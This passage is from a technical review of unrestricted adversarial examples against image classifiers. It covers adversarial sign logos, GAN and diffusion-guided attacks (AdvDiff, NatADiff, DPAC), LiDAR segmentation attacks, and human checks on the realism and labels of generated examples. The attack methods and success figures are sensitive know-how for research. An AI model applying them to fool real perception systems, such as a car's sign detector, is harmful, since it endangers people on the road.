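Kotuliak and colleagues printed nine logos on ordinary paper, 20 centimetres square, and photographed each from six positions. In 33 of the 36 photographs of logos made for the two accurate detectors, the intended detector reported a sign with at least 90% confidence. Neither of two ordinary logos set off any detector. Kotuliak and colleagues describe the adversarial logos as indistinguishable from the GAN's other logos, but report no test with human observers. A search that rewards resemblance to a sign could produce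 logos that drivers would misread too.

### A contest without a distance limit

In these experiments, the attackers chose the generator, the classifier and the number of attempts. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would build classifiers to tell birds from bicycles and anyone could attack them. Attackers would see a defender's code and trained model and could submit any image. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explained that this included new photographs, 3D renderings and the output of generative models.

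A defence would lose if it confidently gave the wrong answer for a single image that people had unanimously labelled a bird or a bicycle. At least three people would judge each image, and one doubtful answer would disqualify the image. This rule is stricter than the majority vote used by Song and colleagues, and would probably have excluded about half of their images. A defence could decline to answer when unsure, but it would have to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

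The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two searched for small pixel changes, and the third shifted and rotated the image. Brown and colleagues warned that beating fixed attacks would prove little. To demonstrate this, they built a trivial defence that added random noise to each image and gave only all-or-nothing answers. The noise kept moving the boundary that one pixel attack tried to follow, and the all-or-nothing answers hid the gradient that the other needed. Both pixel attacks failed, though the underlying classifier was no better than before.

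In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on ordinary images and on every warm-up attack, according to the scoreboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The organisers wrote there that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code in the repository, now listed under Open Philanthropy, last changed in September 2020, and the full contest apparently never opened.

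*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later competition that did take place but had a narrower aim. Contestants altered 5,000 existing photographs without access to the classifiers they had to fool. Human judges gave an image no credit if its meaning had changed, and otherwise rated its quality from 1 to 5. The winner among 1,559 teams, described in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), used a gradient attack on pixels rather than generating images from scratch.

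## How do diffusion models change the search?

A GAN turns a short code into an image in one pass, so a latent search can only change the code. A diffusion model builds the image over many steps, and a search can intervene at each one. Researchers have used such interventions to make detailed, photorealistic images that fool modern classifiers. But small changes add up over the steps, and large ones can move the image off the data manifold.

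### From noise to image

Sampling counts down from pure noise, x_T, to a finished image, x₀. Each step removes part of the noise that the model's network estimates in the current image:

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, y) + σₜε

Here μ is the slightly cleaner image that the network predicts for class y, ε is fresh random noise, and σₜ sets how much of it is added. Some samplers, such as DDIM, can leave out the fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

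Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, generate the latent code of an autoencoder, whose decoder then turns the code into an image, instead of generating pixels directly.

A search can change the starting noise and rerun the sampler, or it can adjust the image slightly at every sampling step, which is called guidance. It can also skip the sampler, encode a real photograph with the autoencoder and change the resulting code.

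### Guidance toward a mistake

The network's noise estimate also gives the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable under the data, written ∇ log p(xₜ). Guidance adds further directions to it. To produce an image of class y that a classifier f labels as ỹ, the sampler follows

∇ log p(xₜ) + ω ∇ log p(y | xₜ) + s ∇ log f(ỹ | xₜ).

The data term, ∇ log p(xₜ), keeps the image realistic. The class term, with weight ω, makes it look more like y, and is usually computed as the difference between the diffusion model's estimates with and without the class label. The last term, with weight s, raises the target classifier f's confidence in the wrong class, ỹ. If f were always right, this term could only turn the image into a ỹ, so the attack depends on there being images that are likely under the diffusion model's distribution for y but that f classifies as ỹ.

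Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, introduced this form of attack. After each ordinary sampling step, they add

σₜ² s ∇ log f(ỹ | xₜ₋₁)

to the image. They also search over the starting noise. Once an image is finished, they compute the gradient of log f(ỹ | x₀), add a multiple of it to x_T and sample again. They add the gradient directly to the noise, which saves them from tracing it back through every sampling step. The diffusion model needs no retraining.

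Dai and colleagues argue that searching with a diffusion model suits detailed photographs better than searching a GAN's codes. A GAN is trained only on randomly drawn codes, not on codes that an attacker has shifted, and because its codes are short, the image is very sensitive to any shift. With a diffusion model, the attacker can make many small changes to a much larger set of numbers, and the later steps can repair some of the damage.

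### NatADiff and the region between two classes

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of guidance and found a weakness. Images generated with it looked almost the same as images generated from the same noise without it. The guidance had in effect added an invisible perturbation to a generated image, as a norm-bounded attack does to a real one. This may be partly due to the test settings, which applied AdvDiff's guidance only for the last fifth of the noise scale.

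NatADiff is designed to produce failures more like those that occur in ordinary photographs. Classifiers often rely on context, so one that associates sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. In one real photograph, ResNet-50 misclassified a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow. NatADiff therefore adds features of the wrong class to the image in a way meant to keep the true class recognizable.

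Suppose the true class is "tiger" and the wrong class "toilet paper". NatADiff changes the sampling in four ways:

1. It splits the class term. Let v(prompt) be the change in the network's noise estimate when it receives a text prompt. Ordinary sampling uses 7.5 × v("tiger"). NatADiff uses 6 × v("tiger") + 1.5 × v("toilet paper and tiger"), which steers toward images that combine the two. The share given to the combined prompt, here 0.2, is μ.
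2. It delays the classifier's gradient. Noise levels run from 1,000 down to 0, and the gradient acts only from 700 on. The classifier has never seen noisy images, so NatADiff gives it the network's current guess at the finished image.
3. It averages the classifier's output over several altered copies of that guess. Invisible perturbations tend to stop working when an image is rotated or cropped, so the averaged gradient favours visible features.
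4. Between levels 800 and 500, it adds noise back and repeats each step several times, which gives the model a chance to correct unrealistic results.

If the image doesn't fool the classifier, NatADiff tries again with stronger guidance, up to five times in all. Generating an image takes about 103 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on nine classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The wrong class was either random or the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in two collections. A lower FID means that the collections are more alike. One comparison used ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs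 that classifiers get wrong. These are the results for images made with ResNet-50's gradients:

| Method and wrong class | Success on ResNet-50 (%) | Average over nine classifiers (%) | FID to ordinary photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff's guidance, random | 99.6 | 39.0 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, similar | 99.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
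| NatADiff, similar | 99.3 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff's images fooled far more of the other classifiers, including two that were adversarially trained. Most of the gain over AdvDiff's guidance came from changes other than the steering toward both classes, since the average was still 52.1% with μ set to zero and a random wrong class. Raising μ to 0.5 brought the average to 69.5%, but some images then showed both objects, and in others the wrong class replaced the true one. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after inspecting images by eye.

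Some of the transfer may not come from the attack. The nine classifiers got an average of 5.7% of unaltered photographs wrong, and a standard pixel attack on ResNet-50 raised the error rates of the other eight only slightly, if at all. AdvDiff's guidance with random wrong classes supposedly adds little more than an invisible perturbation, yet the resulting images fooled those eight between 25.8% and 35.0% of the time. A likely explanation is that classifiers make many mistakes on Stable Diffusion's images even without an attack. The error rate on unguided images would show how much to subtract from NatADiff's success rate.

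It is also unclear whether NatADiff's images resemble the naturally hard photographs in ImageNet-A. They came closer to that dataset than images made with AdvDiff's guidance only when the wrong class was chosen at random, and those NatADiff images were also less like ordinary photographs. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model to alter a photograph slightly and adds no second class, had a distance of 76.8 from ImageNet-A, about the same as NatADiff's best result. A low distance therefore doesn't show that an image fails for the same reason as the photographs in ImageNet-A.

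When Collins and colleagues attacked ViT-H, the largest classifier, using random wrong classes as targets, the images had visible defects and their FID to ordinary photographs rose to 88.0. The average success rate was 73.2%, but they say the defects inflated it.

### Changing the autoencoder's code

The Latent Transfer Attack, whose penalty on large pixel changes was mentioned earlier, uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but not its diffusion model. Shaar and colleagues encode a photograph and adjust the code over 150 gradient steps. At each step, they decode it, resize and crop the picture in four random ways, and average the classifier's loss over the four versions. Every tenth step, they blur the accumulated change to the code.

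With ResNet-50 as the source of gradients, the attack's average success rate of 89.9% is well above NatADiff's, although the two studies used different sets of classifiers. The test conditions probably didn't differ much, since both studies also ran DiffAttack and got similar average success rates of 51.1% and 47.2%.

The Latent Transfer Attack's images are less convincing, however. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack's. One of the pixel attacks scored 19.2%, so working in the latent space did not make the changes harder to see.

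Tests of the attack's separate parts suggest why. Encoding and decoding photographs without any search gave an FID of 34.6. Searching the code without the blurring or the other restraints raised the FID to 122.1, with a success rate of 96.8%. Adding only the blurring lowered the FID to 85.0 and the success rate to 82.0%. The autoencoder is built to reproduce almost any image, so it can also produce many unrealistic ones. The attack doesn't use the diffusion model, which is the part that has learned which codes are probable.

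### Why strong guidance leaves the manifold

An invented example with two pixels shows how the data term and the classifier's gradient oppose each other. Suppose that in real images the first pixel can have any value, while the second, x₂, is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The data then lie close to a horizontal line. For the second pixel, the data term is −100x₂, which pulls the image back toward the line. If the classifier's gradient with respect to x₂ is always 3, guidance adds a push of 3s. The two terms cancel when 100x₂ = 3s, so the image settles at x₂ = 0.03s. With s = 1, it is 0.03 from the line, well within the normal spread. It is three standard deviations away with s = 10 and fifteen standard deviations away with s = 50.

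Real classifiers supply such pushes because their gradients contain many directions that don't correspond to any realistic change. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, propose removing the part of the gradient that competes with the data term. If w is the classifier's gradient and d the data term, they use

u = w − (w·d / d·d) d.

The result is perpendicular to d, so a small step along it barely changes the image's probability. In the two-pixel example, this removes the push away from the line and keeps any movement along it. DPAC then rescales u to a fixed length η and adds it after the ordinary sampling step.

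Lee and colleagues prove that, for an idealized sampler with infinitely small steps, the divergence between guided and unguided sampling equals half the expected total of the squared pushes. This total also limits how far the FID can rise. The proof doesn't apply directly to the version they tested, because of the rescaling.

Lee and colleagues compared DPAC with their own version of AdvDiff, using 1,300 images from 100 ImageNet classes and ResNet-50 as the target. They applied guidance only during the last 40 of 200 steps. At the strongest setting, η = 10, AdvDiff had an FID of 69.4 and a success rate of 100%, while DPAC had an FID of 44.9 and a success rate of 99.6%.

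An attacker has little reason to use that setting, though. AdvDiff succeeded every time at η = 1, with an FID of 35.0. DPAC needed η = 2 to do the same, with an FID of 33.9. A difference of about one point on 1,300 images is small, so DPAC's main benefit is that it does less harm when the strength is set too high. Lee and colleagues also report that DPAC's advantage can shrink with stronger classifiers.

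### Guessing the finished image

Guidance can also go wrong because the classifier has to classify the final image before it has been generated. Early in sampling, the current image is mostly noise, so methods such as NatADiff use the network's estimate of the final image instead. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, studied how this estimate depends on what the network predicts. Training-free guidance steers an existing diffusion model with a separate classifier, without retraining either.

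Write the noisy image as z = ax + (1 − a)ε, where x is the clean image and a rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. Most diffusion models predict the noise ε, and the guess at x is then

(z − (1 − a) × predicted noise) / a.

An error of size δ in the predicted noise becomes an error of δ(1 − a)/a in the guess. At a = 0.05, this multiplies the error by 19. Some newer models predict the velocity, x − ε, which multiplies the error by only 1 − a. Others predict x directly, so the error stays the same. These factors don't show which kind of model is best, because the original errors in the noise and the image may differ in size.

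Lee and Lee therefore trained three networks that differed only in what they predicted. The data lay on two crossed lines embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They generated 10,000 guided samples with each network and counted those that landed as close to a line as 95% of the real data. In 512 dimensions, the rate was 93.3% for the network that predicted the clean data, 21.5% for the one that predicted velocity and 0.5% for the one that predicted noise.

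They also guided large image models toward 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. For each setting, they generated 9,152 images and measured the FID between these and real photographs of the species. At an accuracy of about 26.6%, the FID was 32.9 for the model that predicted clean images, 34.7 for the velocity model and 38.1 for the noise model. Stronger guidance raised the noise model's accuracy to 29.6%, but the images became less like ImageNet photographs in general and repeated a few poses and backgrounds.

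The noise and velocity models give the fairer comparison because they shared an architecture, training data and size, while the clean-image model was larger and worked directly on pixels. Lee and Lee recommend predicting clean images for training-free guidance. Collins and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which predicts noise, so a different model might let an attack use stronger guidance without visible damage. However, Lee and Lee steered images toward the correct species, not toward misclassification.

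Starting guidance late avoids the noisiest estimates, but by then the model has already fixed the image's layout, so only small changes are possible.

### Laser scans of streets

The timing of guidance has a measurable effect in LiDAR, the laser scanning that many self-driving cars use. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) generated scans as 64 × 1,024-pixel images in which each pixel records a distance. They targeted segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or car.

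The diffusion model received a map of the intended classes and produced a matching scan in 50 steps. In the second half of sampling, guidance raised the error of one network, CENet. Bouras and colleagues generated each of 1,024 scans twice from the same starting noise, with and without guidance, so that guidance alone accounted for the difference. They measured each network by the overlap between its predicted regions and the intended ones, averaged over the classes. For comparison, they ran SegPGD, a norm-bounded attack on segmentation, on the unguided scans. Realism is a version of FID for LiDAR, measured against real scans:

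| Attack | Drop in CENet's score (%) | Drop in RangeNet++'s score (%) | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guidance, s = 6 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 108.6 |
| Guidance, s = 10 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.004 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.016 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues emphasize that guidance at s = 6 transferred better to RangeNet++ than SegPGD did with its smallest budget. But with a budget of 0.016, SegPGD damaged both networks more than the strongest guidance did, and its scans stayed closer to real ones. The guided scans look smoother, though, and lack the fine noise that SegPGD leaves at high budgets.

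At s = 6, starting guidance after a quarter of the steps instead of half increased the drop on CENet from 46.8% to 53.6% and the distance from real scans from 108.6 to 123.2. At s = 10, starting it after three quarters of the steps reduced the drop from 64.2% to 50.5% and the distance from 136.1 to 117.2.

These percentages are relative to a very low starting point. On unguided scans, CENet's average overlap was 9.19 out of 100 and RangeNet++'s was 18.91, because both networks were trained on real scans and performed poorly on generated ones. The result for cars is more informative because CENet's overlap started higher, falling from 42.1 to 5.8 at s = 6. But the correct labels come from the map, so if guidance had distorted a car until it no longer looked like one, failing to label it a car would still count as an error.

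### Attacks without a substitute model

All these methods need a classifier's gradients. An attacker who can't see inside the target has to use a substitute model and hope that the images also fool the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) avoids the substitute by searching over written instructions for editing a photograph.

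In each round, a language model that can read images proposes one edit to the background, one to the weather and one to the object's material or colour. The image editor FLUX.2 carries them out, and the target classifier returns its confidence scores. The search favours the edit that brings the classifier closest to a mistake and tries combining it with the others. When an edit causes a mistake, the language model checks that the object is still there and the picture is plausible. The attacker may query the classifier at most 100 times per photograph.

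On 1,000 photographs, the attack's success rate ranged from 77.9% against the classifier MambaVision to 97.7% against a classifier with adversarial training. Successful searches needed an average of 6 to 14 queries, depending on the classifier. The best earlier query-based attack in the comparison fooled MambaVision 20.9% of the time. No people checked the labels used to calculate these success rates, so the rates depend on the language model's judgement.

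The study also shows how much the choice of substitute matters. DiffAttack, which relies on a substitute, fooled MambaVision 83.8% of the time when the substitute was ConvNeXt, but 52.7% when it was ViM. When Song, Go and Jung reused the edited photographs, those made for the classifier Swin also transferred poorly, fooling MambaVision only 36.7% of the time, less than half the rate of a direct search. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the substitute was a poor match, not that the target is reliable. The study did not test AdvDiff or NatADiff, so it doesn't show how much their transfer rates would change with a different substitute.

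Some instructions also worked on new photographs. Song, Go and Jung took the instructions they had found by attacking Swin and applied them to 21,500 other images of the same classes, without any further search. The average error rate across eleven classifiers was 43.4%. Instructions from a version of the method without the guided search gave 31.1%, so the search added about 12 points. The remaining errors came from ordinary mistakes and the effects of editing in general.

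## How can one tell that a generated example is realistic and correctly labelled?

A latent search is counted as successful whenever the classifier's answer differs from the label requested from the generator. The classifier may be wrong, but the generator may also have produced an image that doesn't match the label. Restricting the search makes it less common for generator errors to be counted as classifier errors, but it still happens, so researchers also show the images to people who don't know the intended label.

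### Which network made the mistake?

Suppose that a generator produces 10,000 digits, 2% of which don't show the requested digit, and that a classifier misreads 1% of all digits. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the images divide as follows:

| | Classifier reads the digit correctly | Classifier misreads the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Generator drew the requested digit | 9,702 | 98 |
| Generator drew a different digit | 198 | 2 |

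The classifier disagrees with the requested label about 296 times, but only 98 of these disagreements (a third) are classifier failures. In the other 198 cases, the classifier is right. If the generator's error rate is g and the classifier's is c, the share of real failures is approximately

(1 − g)c / [(1 − g)c + g(1 − c)].

The problem gets worse as classifiers improve. With the same generator and a classifier that errs on 0.1% of images, only about 5% of the disagreements are real failures. For 90% of the disagreements to be real failures with the original classifier, the generator could mislabel only about one image in 900.

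These figures apply to random sampling. A search may find one kind of mistake more easily than the other, which can raise or lower the share. Human votes on the attack by Song and colleagues measure this share directly, at 88.8% against the stronger certified classifier.

Song and colleagues also used the bound on random linear maps described earlier to argue that the classifier is usually the source of the error. To apply the bound to real networks, they treated each network as a random linear map near each input. With p = 0.01, the bound on the average change per output is about 112ηK for a generator with 100 inputs and 784 outputs, and about 1,613ηK for a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs.

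Even with that strong assumption, the comparison is weak. A step of size η in the code need not produce a step of size η in the pixels, and the two networks may have different values of K. Both results are also upper limits, so a high limit doesn't show that the classifier is unstable, although a low one does show that the generator is stable. And the argument covers only changes made during the search, so it doesn't rule out a starting image that already shows the wrong digit.

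### Restricting the search

Training a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, prevents most changes of label, but it can still fail where classes overlap. Suppose a shape makes up 1 in 1,000 handwritten 5s and 3 in 1,000 handwritten 6s, and the two digits are equally common. A perfect generator of 5s will sometimes produce this shape, which will then be labelled 5. But among real digits the shape is a 6 three times out of four, so by Stutz and colleagues' definition a classifier that predicts 6 is correct.

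An auxiliary classifier can reject images that don't seem to show the requested class, but it also rejects some real failures. In the example with 10,000 digits, suppose it catches 90% of the 198 wrongly drawn digits and shares half of the target classifier's mistakes. About 20 false failures and 49 real ones remain, so the share of real failures rises from 33% to 71%. The real failures it rejects are the ones that fool both classifiers, and these may be the most important to find. The check is weaker if the search follows the auxiliary classifier's gradient, because the search can find images that this classifier wrongly accepts.

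A code can also be very unusual even if each of its ten numbers stays within Stutz and colleagues' limit of −2 to 2. If all ten numbers equal 2, the code's length is 6.3, and a random code is at least that long only about once in 60,000 draws. The small search radius of 0.3 keeps most searches away from such codes, but a limit on the length of the whole code would exclude them directly.

### When the data fall into separate pieces

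Even a very likely code can produce an unrealistic image if the data form separate groups. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, studied this problem in defences that replace each input with the nearest output of a generator before classifying it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The data of each class lie on their own piece of the manifold, with a little noise around it.
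2. If the gaps between the pieces are wide compared with the noise, some density threshold separates them. The points above the threshold form islands, and no island contains data from two classes.
3. The codes come from one or more bell-shaped distributions. The likely codes form at most as many islands as there are distributions, so a single normal distribution gives one island.
4. A continuous generator can bend and stretch an island but can't tear it apart. If the data have more islands than the codes, one island of outputs has to cover at least two classes and some of the space between them.

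A continuous generator that reaches both classes must produce some points between them, but their density can be below the threshold, contrary to what Jang and colleagues conclude. This is because the generator lowers the density of its outputs where it stretches the space of codes. Suppose that an "image" has one pixel, with one class near −1 and the other near 1, and that the codes come from a standard normal distribution. If the generator crosses the gap as the code goes from −0.01 to 0.01, only 0.8% of random codes land between the classes, and a steeper crossing makes them rarer. If the noise in the data is also bell-shaped, a continuous generator can match the data distribution exactly.

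In-between outputs must therefore exist, but they can be rare. A latent search can still find them, because it moves toward codes where the classifier's answer changes, and a good classifier's answer changes in the gap. Limiting the search to likely codes doesn't help here, because the code in the middle of the gap is 0, the most likely code.

Jang and colleagues tested their argument on three sets of points in the plane: two half-moons, three spiral arms and two concentric circles. They trained two generators on each set. The "class-ignorant" generator drew its codes from one fewer bell-shaped distribution than there were classes. The "class-aware" generator had one distribution per class and learned each class separately. In plots of the likely outputs, the class-ignorant generator produced bridges between the classes, while the class-aware generator generally kept them apart.

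They then moved points on the curves 0.2 away from them and searched each generator's range for the nearest output, which should have been the original point. The projection error is the distance between the two:

| Data | Average error, class-ignorant | Average error, class-aware | Share of error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 | 23% |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 | 29% |
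| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 | 26% |

Jang and colleagues summarize this as a reduction to 30% of the original error. Part of the improvement comes from where the searches started, rather than from removing the bridges. The class-aware version started a search on each class's piece, whereas the class-ignorant one could start on the wrong piece and get stuck there. On the spirals, the points had been moved 0.2 from their original positions, and even the class-aware generator left them farther away than that on average.

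*MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020) applied a similar idea to handwritten digits. It started with a VAE that cleans up images before classification, and added training terms that kept different digits apart in the latent space or rewarded outputs that the classifier labelled correctly. With these terms, the classifier's accuracy under a standard pixel attack rose from 97.3% with the plain VAE to between 98.3% and 98.8%. Its accuracy under an attack on the latent space fell from 44.4% to between 38.6% and 43.5%.

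The second result may be partly a measurement error. Morlock and Wang plotted the attacked codes and found that the attack had moved them toward the clusters of other digits, so the decoded images looked more like those digits. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

### Images that people disagree about

Some images near the boundary between two classes have no clear label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, made such images by guiding a diffusion model toward digits that two classifiers would label differently, for example as a 3 and a 7, or to which a single classifier would give equal probability of being either. After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing control questions, they had 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, or about six per image. Participants disagreed about the digit in more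 than half of the images.

An attacker could count many of these images as successes. If the generator was supposed to draw a 3 and the classifier answers "7", that counts as an error, even if half of the people who see the image also answer "7". NatADiff is especially prone to this problem because it steers toward a combination of two classes, and Collins and colleagues count every misclassification as a success.

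A classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which images are ambiguous. For one of Wei and colleagues' networks, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.08. The correlation rose to 0.74 after they trained the network on people's answers, so a network trained this way might be able to screen out ambiguous images before anyone labels them.

People and classifiers can also draw the boundary in different places. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used generated pictures that changed gradually from a duck to a rabbit. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the series, while classifiers favoured "rabbit" more strongly. The difference was smaller for pictures between an elephant and a rabbit. For a picture between the two switching points, most people would disagree with the classifier,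 but many would agree.

The voting rule determines how many ambiguous images count as failures. Suppose 60% of people see a 3 in an ambiguous image. With five voters, "3" wins a majority 68% of the time but is unanimous only 8% of the time. For a clear image that 98% of people read as a 3, the vote is unanimous 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore removes most ambiguous images, along with about a tenth of the clear ones.

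### What to ask people

A label check is most informative when people choose from all the classes and can also reject the image, as Song and colleagues' workers could. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), 60 people labelled 200 images and had a similar option, "Other / I don't know". Their majority votes were correct for 94% of the real images that a diffusion-based attack had altered, but images generated from scratch were harder to label. A pilot study in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019) instead asked a yes-or-no question, whether adversarial images were "semantically sound". A yes doesn't show that the person would have chosen the intended label unprompted.

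With a good generator, nearly all examples can keep their intended labels. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) had three workers label each of 4,800 images of scenes and objects made with StyleGAN, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended label. The rate was 99.7% when the attack changed only the generator's noise inputs, which control fine detail, and 98.7% when it changed the style inputs, which have broader effects.

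In a separate test in the same study, workers judged 74.3% of the noise-based images and 70.8% of the style-based ones to be real, both less than four percentage points below the rate for ordinary StyleGAN images. This comparison, which Song and colleagues' test of realism lacked, shows that the attack itself did little to make the images look less real.

More recent attacks have done badly in a larger test of realism. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 people rate real and adversarial photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). The attacks altered real photographs to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three changed colours, and three used diffusion models. The last column compares the adversarial images with real ones by Fréchet distance, which works like FID but uses features from a newer network:

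| Attack | Method | Success on classifier (%) | Rating of adversarial images | Rating of real images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
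| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |

Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted a difference of 0.2 points between real and adversarial images, but the smallest difference they found was 1.1, for AdvPP. The changes needed to fool an undefended classifier might be less visible. The ratings also don't show whether the labels are still correct. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as one whose label is unchanged, among other conditions, but they tested only whether images looked modified. A lizard with strange red patches looks edited but is still plainly a lizard. The labels of ACA's images are more doubtful, since the images often show the main object in an abstract form.

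The automated measures ranked the attacks almost in the reverse order of the human ratings. Natural Color Fool had the best Fréchet distance and the worst human rating, while AdvPP had the worst distance and the best rating. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that automated measures can't replace people. But sample size probably explains part of the reversal, because Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small collections, and the calculation used about 240 images for AdvPP and 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. Scores for individual images avoid that problem, but even the best of the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tested rarely correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings.

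They also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can read images, as a cheaper alternative to human raters. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, against about £215 for a human study. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to at least 88% of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It was therefore least reliable on ACA and AdvPP, the two diffusion attacks whose ratings came closest to those of real photographs. Newer models may do better.

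## Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

Where researchers have measured them, the changes that norm-bounded attacks find point almost entirely away from the data manifold. It is less clear whether this explains why the attacks succeed. The usual explanation, the off-manifold hypothesis, is that a network learns from its training data only how to classify inputs on the manifold. Its predictions just off the manifold are then unreliable, so an attack only has to move an input off it. Later work has proposed other explanations, which partly conflict.

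### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Stutz and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They attacked 1,000 test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and looked for the point on the manifold closest to each successful adversarial example.

The FONTS manifold is known exactly. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, a search kept the letter and typeface fixed and varied the six other numbers in the code to find the closest image on the manifold. That image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. This means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

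On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold, so they used the flat space through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The ordinary adversarial examples again lay about as far from this space as from the original image, while 667 examples from latent search lay closer to the space. The two kinds of example remained distinguishable when the researchers centred the space on the average of the neighbours instead of on the original image.

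These results need to be compared with random noise, which is also nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. The FONTS manifold has six adjustable numbers and its images have 784 pixels, so 99.6% of the length of a typical random perturbation is perpendicular to the manifold. For the 50-dimensional space on EMNIST, the figure is 96.8%. The measurements show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more than random noise does.

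Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect attacks perpendicular to the manifold. If a well-trained network has the same near-zero loss everywhere on the manifold around x, the gradient of the loss has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave the manifold. This argument fails near any on-manifold adversarial example, where the loss is not constant.

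Recent work still relies on the hypothesis. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that pixel gradients mostly push images off the manifold, and adds a step that pulls them back. *GeoDetect* (2026) found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. Attacks shifted image embeddings toward directions that the embeddings of clean images rarely use.

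### Directions in which the data vary

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared attacks by how much real images vary in the directions the attacks follow. The eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the images along its eigenvector. Xiao and colleagues treat high-variance directions as approximately on the manifold and low-variance directions as off it.

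They attacked images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured how the variances changed. Pixel attacks on a network trained to resist pixel attacks increased the smallest variances, while latent attacks on a network trained to resist latent attacks increased the largest.

Their explanation uses a model in which each class has a bell-shaped distribution. The loss measures how unlikely an image is, and grows with

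Σᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2λᵢ,

where μᵢ is the class average and λᵢ the variance in direction i. Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. A typical image is 1 away from the average in the first and 0.1 away in the second. Moving it outward by another 0.1 raises the loss by 0.105 in the first direction and by 1.5 in the second, so a pixel attack prefers the second.

In a latent search, the generator scales each direction by its standard deviation. A step of 0.1 in the code therefore moves the image by 0.1 in the first direction or 0.01 in the second, and either step raises the loss by 0.105. The search no longer favours the low-variance direction, and equal steps in the code change the image mostly along the high-variance one.

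Adversarial training in this model fits a wider distribution. Against pixel attacks, it multiplies each variance by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is a penalty on the size of the perturbation. With L = 100, the variance of 1 grows by 2% and the variance of 0.01 by 162%. Training on latent attacks multiplies both by the same factor, if the data lie exactly on the manifold. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training neglects on-manifold failures. However, the loss in their model measures how unusual an image is, and an unusual image may still be easy to classify.

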